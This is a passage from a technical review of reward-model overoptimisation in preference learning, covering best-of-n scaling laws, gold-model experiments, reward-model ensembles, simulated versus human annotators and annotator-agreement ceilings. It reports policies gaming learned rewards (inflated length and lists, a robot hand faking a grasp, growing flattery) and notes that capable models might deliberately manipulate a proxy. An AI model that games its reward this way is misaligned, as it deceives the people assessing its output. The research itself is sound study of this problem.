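$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking all the answers the starting policy could give by their proxy score. Let $v$ be the share of answers that a given answer beats. For a random answer, $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, $v$ has density $nv^{n-1}$. The divergence between these two distributions is $\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log(nv^{n-1})\,dv$, which equals the formula above. This derivation assumes that no two answers tie, but real policies sometimes give the same answer more than once. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, a policy that always gave the same answer would have a divergence of zero for any $n$.

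With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$, and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta = 5$.

| Answers drawn per prompt | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
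| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten samples give 72% of the greatest possible gain, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes 43 times the compute and makes the result slightly worse. With these coefficients, nobody would draw enough samples to lose the whole gain. A worse proxy could change that. At $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score is back to zero after about 150 samples.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its formula cannot be right near the start, where the slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so knowing that a KL value is safe for one method is little help in judging the other. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

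The best evidence for the best-of-n law is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats), and the formula extrapolated well. This is more convincing than a good fit to old data, since many curves could have fitted the early points. The extrapolation is modest, though, because sixty times as many samples only raise $d$ from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they made no advance prediction and checked only that a fit to the early part of a curve also matched the later part.

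They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is unfortunate for developers, who see only the proxy score, not the gold one, in real training.

The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies gave higher gold scores. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times in training made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

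Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made training converge earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification to distinguish the ways this happens.

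In a regressional Goodhart effect, the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, and choosing the highest proxy score partly means choosing lucky noise. Let $X$ be the gold reward, $Z$ independent noise, and $\hat X = X + Z$ the proxy. If $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

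Suppose both averages are zero, the gold reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The fraction is then 0.8, so an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 3.2. In both cases the expected gold score is lower than the proxy score, but it rises as the proxy score rises, so this effect alone cannot explain a fall in the gold score.

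In an extremal Goodhart effect, the proxy has learned a relationship that holds in the training data but breaks down outside it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training pairs because none of them is very long. The proxy learns to reward length, the policy writes longer and longer answers, and at some point the extra length stops helping or does harm.

Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal effects, and infer regressional effects from the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score. This is an interpretation of the curves, and they note that noise of a different shape could also make the gold score fall. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They modelled which words tend to follow which in the proxy's training data, and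 used this to sort a policy's answers into familiar and unfamiliar ones. They paired each answer with one from the starting policy. The proxy and the gold model gave the higher score to the same answer in 75.9% of pairs with familiar answers, but in only 58.1% of pairs with unfamiliar ones; guessing would give 50%. Unfamiliar answers also became more common as training continued.

A policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because their models were too weak, and they warn that the laws may break down for models capable of it.

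### A test bench for remedies

The set-up soon became the standard way to test remedies for overoptimisation. Its appeal is easy to see in Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their idea was to train several proxies instead of one and to distrust answers on which the proxies disagree. They used five proxies with the same training data and the same pretrained starting point, differing only in random details of training. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

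$$R = \text{mean}(R_i) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_i)$$

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, as the gold model. Their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of proxy reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, removed overoptimisation entirely in the main experiments, whether or not some labels were flipped to add noise. Averaging the scores failed when labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced overoptimisation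 but needed a small KL penalty to remove it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preference data labelled by people and reached what they call more negative conclusions than these results, which had looked like a near-complete solution. They trained reward models from five separately pretrained versions of the same network, which should make an ensemble more diverse. These ensembles did better than ones that shared their pretraining, and both did better than single models. But the policies still learned tricks that every member of the ensemble rewarded. Summaries doubled in length, and an assistant optimised for helpfulness wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data.

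Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and training, so the source of the labels may not fully explain their different results. Neither study had people judge the results; Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a remedy's success against a gold model as proof that it will work with human labels.

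Researchers have also used the set-up to study repeated rounds of training. If each round trains a new reward model on fresh labels and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning law predicts that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found in simulation that overoptimisation tends to shrink over successive rounds, which agrees with the direction of the prediction.

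A practical difficulty is that the gold model must be better than the proxies to make sense as their standard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for its smaller policies and a commercial language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, for its larger ones. It therefore measures small and large policies against different standards.

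### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Their argument treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ such draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, even a perfect reader of the data could do no better than pick the best of those. The KL budget limits the choice in a similar way, because picking the best of $m$ answers uses roughly $\log m$ nats. If a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given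 prompt, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

and that suitable data and a suitable policy can achieve the same rate of growth. Suppose $M$ is 300,000 and $p$ is 1%. The data term is then about 8.7, so a KL budget beyond 8.7 nats does not raise the ceiling, and may lead to overoptimisation. Ten times as much data would raise the ceiling by only about 12%.

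To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n reached.

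For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. So the returns to more data clearly diminish very fast. The evidence for the square root is much weaker, because a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, however, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin.

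The experiments mainly test the part of the law that concerns data, since Gao and colleagues had already reported the growth with $\sqrt{K}$. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and left policy training and human preferences to future work. The assumption that rewards are independent is also strong. In practice, people train reward models because a comparison between two answers provides information about many similar answers.

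### From gold scores to people

The main strength of a gold model is that researchers can use it to score as many answers as they need. Coste and colleagues scored 12.5 million answers for a single best-of-n curve, and anyone with the same gold model can repeat the measurement exactly. Human raters could not judge that many answers or reproduce their judgements exactly.

The method also isolates one source of error. The labels are correct by definition, so any gap between the proxy and gold scores must come from learning a reward from a limited set of labels. Gao and colleagues therefore showed that overoptimisation can happen in language models even when the labels are perfect, which means better annotators would not be enough to prevent it. Tien and colleagues had already found the same in simulated robots.

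Using a gold reward model leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the method's main limitation. They give the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball. The labellers wanted it to grasp the ball, but their labels rewarded it for looking as if it did. In a gold-model experiment, whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good, so this kind of failure cannot occur, and the experiment measures only the overoptimisation that arises after labelling.

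Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not transfer to people because reward models are correlated with one another. There are several reasons to think a gold model is an easier target than people are.

A gold reward model acts as a single judge and gives each answer a number, so its preferences cannot go round in a circle, as a group's can in the example from Pukdee and colleagues. It also scores a given answer the same way every time. Randomly flipping a quarter of the labels imitates how often people disagree, but people's errors are not random. Random flips average out over many labels, but if annotators consistently overrate confident answers, more labels will teach the proxy to overrate them too.

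A gold model also resembles the proxy. Both are neural networks that score an answer to a prompt, and often both started from similar pretrained language models, so the proxy is well suited to copying the gold model. Researchers make the gold model much larger to compensate, but this mostly makes its judgements more detailed. It still cannot do some things that people can, such as try out the advice and see whether it works.

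Related networks tend to make the same mistakes, so a gold model can miss the mistakes it shares with a proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by using one reward model to choose the best of several answers and others to score the choice. Reward models with the same pretraining as the first scored the chosen answer significantly higher than reward models with different pretraining did. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a prompted language model detected more overoptimisation than a large reward model trained on the same human data as the proxies.

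All this suggests that gold-model experiments make preference learning look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse. The gold model learned from human judgements of ordinary answers, and heavy optimisation produces strange ones, so a drop in the gold score may partly be the gold model's mistake. Gao and colleagues' riddle shows how much a gold score can differ from common sense. The best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, described as a defect that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge.

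One safeguard is to add an outside judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as having exploited its gold model if its gold score improves while its GPT-4 rating gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) took their gold model and proxies from a single model family. They used a different model to check part of their results, but the check was inconclusive.

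Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful version so far in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They averaged the scores of two gold models built on language models from different developers, and trained policies against much smaller proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, probably because they penalised KL throughout. They also tested whether a policy can exploit a proxy more easily when both come from the same model family. Proxies scored their own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high from the start, and optimisation did not enlarge this bonus. Using a policy and proxy from the same family may therefore matter less than feared, but this does not settle whether using a proxy and gold model from the same family matters.

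The two gold models picked the same winner in 91.4% of test pairs, while two judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the combined gold score in 85.4% and 86.4%. Both gold models are versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which may be why they agree with each other more than the outside judges agree with them. The outside judges were also language models, so these figures don't measure how often a person would have agreed.

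## Checking simulated annotators against human annotators

The most direct way to check a simulated annotator is to run the same experiment with simulated and human labels and see whether researchers would draw the same conclusions. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained several methods on simulated labels and scored the results with simulated annotators, then trained the same methods on human labels and had people score them. The goal was to find out in simulation which methods work, so the paper counted the simulator as a success if it ranked the methods as people did.

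### The same experiment with and without people

The simulator was a pool of 13 annotators, each a different combination of a prompt and an OpenAI model. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used the older Davinci003. The team also flipped 25% of the training labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of a single person. They didn't flip labels when scoring finished models, because random flips move every win rate towards 50% without changing the models' ranking.

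For the human version, the team tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and kept the 16 whose answers agreed most with the researchers' own. They labelled the training pairs, which came from 10,000 instructions, for about $3,000. Every method started from the same model, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. Annotators scored each model by comparing its answers with Davinci003's on 805 test instructions. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won, with a standard error of just under two percentage points.

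| Method | Simulated labels and scoring | Human labels and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO, the usual algorithm) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 example answers, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 example answers, no preferences (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the winning answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

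The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. The only difference is that the two models trained without preferences swap places. *AlpacaFarm* gives a headline figure of 0.98, but this includes models the team scored without training. Some of those are easy to rank. People preferred GPT-4's answers to Davinci003's 70% of the time, and the original LLaMA's only 7% of the time.

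Only four of the six methods learn from preferences. Simulated annotators ranked those four in the same order as people did, which a random ordering would do one time in 24. This is decent evidence, but only about the order. Fine-tuning on winning answers made no difference in simulation but lowered the win rate by six points with people. A researcher using the simulator would have picked the best method correctly, but could have been misled about whether a method helped at all.

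### Why agreement on labels is not enough

A more common check is to count how often a simulated annotator gives the same label as people. *AlpacaFarm* compared annotators with the majority vote of three people. Without the random flips, the simulated pool agreed with the majority 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed 66%. A single GPT-4 prompt did at least as well as the pool. The flips lowered the pool's agreement further, since flipping a quarter of the labels would reduce 65% to about 57.5%.

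By this measure, GPT-4 alone was the better simulator, but training on its labels did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels and with the pool's noisy labels. A researcher relying on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that one can safely optimise for much longer than is possible with human labels, and that best-of-1,024 is much better than PPO, when people preferred PPO.

The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. One annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the pool with flips, 26% for the pool without them, and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can copy a consistent annotator closely, which leaves fewer errors for a policy to exploit. Rates of agreement with the human majority don't show this difference, because an annotator who departs from the majority at random can have the same rate as one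 who departs from it in the same way every time.

The simulator matched the human pattern partly by design, however. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. Their experiments are good evidence that noisy labels can cause overoptimisation, but weaker evidence that the simulator would predict an effect not already seen with human annotators. Noise is not the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noiseless labels.

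Some researchers still check only the labels. *PanicToCalm* (2025), which presents a counselling chatbot for panic attacks, used GPT-4o to simulate preferences and had three experts judge 50 of the pairs of answers. The experts' majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them. This suggests that GPT-4o usually picks the answer experts would pick, but it doesn't show that training on its labels would have the same effects as training on theirs.

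Consistency could matter a great deal in research on which pairs are worth labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing pairs, and uses a large language model as the annotator to make large controlled comparisons affordable. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* used a gold model as the annotator and recommends labelling pairs whose two responses the current policy barely distinguishes. If people also find those pairs hard, their labels would be close to random and the advice might fail.

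### A more realistic simulator can train a worse policy

*AlpacaFarm* also asked people to judge policies trained entirely on simulated labels. The policy trained on the realistic pool won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the 44% won by the model it started from. The policy trained on labels from GPT-4 alone won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%.

The team describe a trade-off in which a faithful simulator reproduces people's inconsistency, but inconsistent labels make poor training data. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

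The policy trained with PPO on the noisy labels seems to have learned something that the simulated annotators reward and people do not, so noise is probably not the whole explanation. According to the simulated annotators, this training raised the win rate from 37% to 47%, while people saw no improvement. If noise had simply made the policy worse, both groups should have noticed. The ranking comparison could not reveal this disagreement because the team retrained each method on human labels before people scored it. A simulator can therefore rank methods correctly and still badly misjudge a particular policy.

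### How far the result carries

The *AlpacaFarm* comparison covered a handful of methods, one base model with 7 billion parameters, and fairly simple instructions with no follow-up questions. The simulated annotators were also much more capable than the models trained on their preferences, whereas developers of the strongest models do not have a much stronger model to use as the annotator.

The team selected a small pool of workers for agreement with the team's own judgements, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Guessing between two options would produce the same rate, so the worker may just have been careless. Still, screening people by their agreement with GPT-4 tends to raise the measured agreement between people and a simulator built partly on GPT-4.

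Training settings transferred less well than rankings from simulated to human annotators. The team chose a KL penalty for PPO that was ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones. Researchers who used the simulated setting with human labels would have constrained the policy much less than the team did.

People and simulated annotators also preferred similar styles. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. A simulator of human labels should reproduce these preferences, but the two versions of the experiment may then agree partly because both reward length. PPO on human labels more than doubled the average length of answers, from 278 characters to 683. The team could not tell whether training had made answers more accurate. Both policies made errors when asked who made Berlin. The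 one trained on human labels called Otto von Bismarck a mayor, and the one trained on simulated labels credited the "Tubal and Jabal tribes". If both kinds of annotator overrate long answers, their agreement is weak evidence that either version recovered the target preference.

### Second evaluators

To avoid running everything twice, researchers who use gold models or language-model judges sometimes check only the final result with a second evaluator. In gold-model studies, the second evaluator is often another language model, such as GPT-4 in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. Dai and colleagues ran one experiment in what they call a non-synthetic setting, with a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset instead of gold labels. They then had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers, though they refer to the results as human evaluation. By the end of training, ordinary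 PPO won 47% of comparisons with the starting model, and their own method won 62%.

Raychev and colleagues used their gold model to compare story-writing policies trained with two kinds of judge. Policies usually scored higher when their judges gave a verdict immediately than when their judges reasoned first. To check this, the researchers had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of their settings. It favoured the policies trained with immediate-verdict judges in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 63%).

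This doesn't settle which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold model's ratings exaggerated the difference. On the usual Elo scale, those ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82% in these two settings, both above the top of that interval. The second evaluator belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the gold model, so we might expect it to agree with the gold model more than a person would.

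Some recent work on other training methods uses people as a second evaluator. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four language-model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the base policy in 13.3%. The majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% and the base policy in 8.7%. People called far more ties, but with ties excluded, the trained policy won 83% of comparisons judged by the models and 85% of those judged by people. The human annotators were not experts, and the sample was small.

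*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that people and a language-model judge agreed on the direction of all six comparisons in a small human check. Checking its full set of experiments this way would have required about 20,000 human judgements. At AlpacaFarm's rate of roughly 30 cents per judgement, that would cost about $6,000, which is a lot for one check but not prohibitive.

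### Recent comparisons with people

AlpacaFarm trained and scored the same methods twice, once in simulation and once with people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this full comparison with current models, though the closest ones each cover part of it.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated annotators' scoring with that of real people. In the study, 530 people who had contributed to the earlier PRISM dataset each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each person, using that person's profile. In one version it ranked transcripts of the person's own conversations, and in another it held new conversations and ranked those.

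The simulated and human scores for the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. But the version of the simulation that used the real transcripts reversed the top two, ranking a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences above a model personalised to each user. The reversal is not surprising, because people had only slightly preferred the personalised model, but it meant the simulation gave the wrong answer to one of the study's main questions, whether personalisation helps.

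GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It identified a person's favourite chatbot in 40% of trials when it read the transcripts and in 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of trials. Kirk and colleagues also found that the chatbot's next reply tended to be more flattering when a real user became more flattering, but less flattering when a simulated user did.

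In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training with simulated users, who talk to an assistant, rather than simulated annotators, who label its answers. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, and language-model judges supplied the reward. Then 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

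Training an assistant with a language model prompted to play a user raised the judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulated user. But people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. When the assistant was instead trained with a simulated user fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

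Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant with a simulated user that was not used in its training could be a practical substitute for a human study. This test ranked their assistants sensibly but overstated how much the first assistant improved on the untrained one. The first assistant scored 12 points higher when tested with the simulated user built from real messages. The human study covered only writing, which may account for some of the difference between the simulated and human results.

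These studies used models that are now old, but Suh and colleagues found little sign that stronger models simulate people better when prompted to role-play. Training with newer and larger role-playing models did not produce significantly better assistants, as judged by language models on a benchmark of real user requests. A larger model did help when they fine-tuned it on real users' messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, and found that the simulated users were more cooperative, more alike and often more generous in their ratings.

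## Agreement with human labels held back from training

A human study for every new method is expensive, and most teams that train reward models already have thousands of human labels. The usual test reuses them. Researchers keep some labelled pairs out of training and count how often the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that the person chose. This share is the held-out accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{w,i}) > r(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\big]$$

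Random guessing would match the human labels 50% of the time. Only the order of the two scores counts, so a reward model that scores the Ramaphosa answer 0.01 higher than the other answer gets the same result as one that scores it 10 higher.

### What researchers hold back

The least demanding version of the test holds back some pairs but keeps the same annotators and kinds of prompt. It checks whether the reward model has learned these annotators' habits or only memorised their choices. Holding back pairs at random can weaken this check, because the held-back pairs may share answers with the training pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. If a random tenth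 of the pairs were held back, nearly every answer in the test would also have appeared in training. Ouyang and colleagues instead split their prompts by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and test data.

In a harder version of this test, researchers train the reward model on labels from some annotators and test it on labels from others, to see whether it has learned preferences that other people share. They can also hold back whole types of prompt, or all the answers written by certain models, to see whether the learned preferences carry over to new material.

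Agreement can fall sharply when the test data differ from the training data in several ways at once. *TASTE* (2026) introduces a dataset of professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs and uses it to test HPSv2.1, an image scorer trained on over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. HPSv2.1 agreed with the majority of five designers on only 54.3% of pairs, the highest rate among the nine existing systems tested. The people, the prompts and the kind of image had all changed, so the result doesn't show which change lowered agreement.

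In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues measured more cleanly how much accuracy a reward model loses when only the labellers change. They divided their labellers, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI who had done well on a screening test, into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. For comparison, the labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). A separate group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points).

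A loss of about three points suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the labellers. But all the labellers worked on the same project, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

### What score is possible

InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of labels, and its labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These similar figures don't show that the reward models had done as well as possible.

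Suppose each pair has a right answer that all the annotators are trying to give, and each label matches it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If agreement is 73%, $p$ is about 0.84. A perfect model, which always picked the right answer, would match 84% of the labels.

Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two annotators again agree 73% of the time, on all of the first group and half of the second. But no model can do better than chance on the evenly split pairs, so the best possible score is also 73%.

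These two cases are the extremes. For any pair, let $q$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular answer. Agreement is the average of $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ over all pairs, while the best possible accuracy is the average of $q$. If agreement is $a$, it follows that

$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's reward models may therefore have been at their limit, or about 11 points short of it. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

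A model's highest possible agreement with annotators is at least as high as their agreement with each other, though researchers often treat the two as equal. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether they are equal. Two simulated annotators labelled items with a lot of random error, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Measured by F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other and the model scored 0.67 against them. The model scored higher because its answers had no random error, so only the annotators' labels added noise to the comparison. In other simulations, the model scored below the annotators' agreement with each other when it lacked too much of the information they used.

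The ceiling also depends on how researchers combine several labels into one. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and every pair has a right answer that they sometimes miss, a perfect model would score about 93% against the majority label of three annotators, compared with 84% against a single annotator's label. If annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling stays at 73%, because the majority label on a split pair is as random as a single label.

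In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of research reports and used the majority vote as the label. The experts agreed with one another 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. The paper's method scored 65.7%. With three experts per pair, the upper bound could be anywhere from 71% to 92%, so the method could be about 6 to 26 points short of it.

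More labels per pair help narrow the range. The five designers in *TASTE* were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%. The table compares these splits with those the two extreme cases would produce at the same rate of agreement, 57.6%.

| | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| Every pair has a right answer, which each designer picks 69.5% of the time | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% |
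| Designers all agree on some pairs and flip coins on the rest | 20.5% | 26.5% | 53.0% |

The first case fits much better, and under it a perfect model would match the majority on about 83% of pairs. The paper proposes two lower ceilings, 74.1% and 76.7%, and warns that any score above 78% is suspect. The 74.1% figure is how often a typical designer agrees with a majority that includes the designer's own vote, so a model could exceed it. The 76.7% figure assumes that no model can beat chance on three-to-two splits, but if there is a right answer, three designers are more likely to have found it than two. The best model trained on the designers' choices scored 61.1%, well below all of these ceilings, so it does not yet matter which one is correct.

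With few labels per item, estimates of the ceiling are very unstable. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a system that names the emotion in a piece of text, using data with about three annotators per item. Depending on the statistical method, the estimated share of the system's errors due to unavoidable disagreement between annotators ranged from 38% to 103%. A figure over 100% means that the system did better than the estimated ceiling. The only claim that held under every check was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

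These calculations also require annotators to work independently. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports, and their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their answers. Discussion may have corrected real mistakes, or the more confident annotators may have persuaded the others. Either way, the later answers weren't independent, so the 85% figure can't be used in the formula.

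### Reward-model benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, which hold back prompts, answers and labels together. RewardBench, the first widely used one, is nearly saturated. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

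*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The top score in that paper was 84.1%. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a language-model judge a structured evaluation procedure, reached 85.0%.

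Neither figure measures agreement with people's preferences, because Malik and colleagues considered preferences too subjective to be a good target and scored correctness instead. For example, they checked mathematics by majority vote among model answers and then by hand, and used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions. The PPE benchmark has a separate part that uses real people's preferences between two answers. The table shows some of the results that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected.

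| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% |

GPT-4o did worse than the two 70-billion-parameter models on both versions of RewardBench but predicted people's preferences better. In a larger table in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), 70.6% was still the highest score on PPE's human preferences. One model in the table scored 76.7% on RewardBench 2 but 52.3% on human preferences, barely better than guessing. The model that scored 70.6% is from the same series as the gold models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, so its score gives some idea of how often a gold model can disagree with the people it replaces. Some of that disagreement may arise because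 people disagree with each other.

Accuracy varies a lot with the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models against the votes of real users, leaving out ties. The proprietary model matched 87.5% of votes on mathematics and 73.9% on coding, and the public one matched 70.8% and 57.3%. Leaving out ties probably raises the scores by removing some of the hardest cases.

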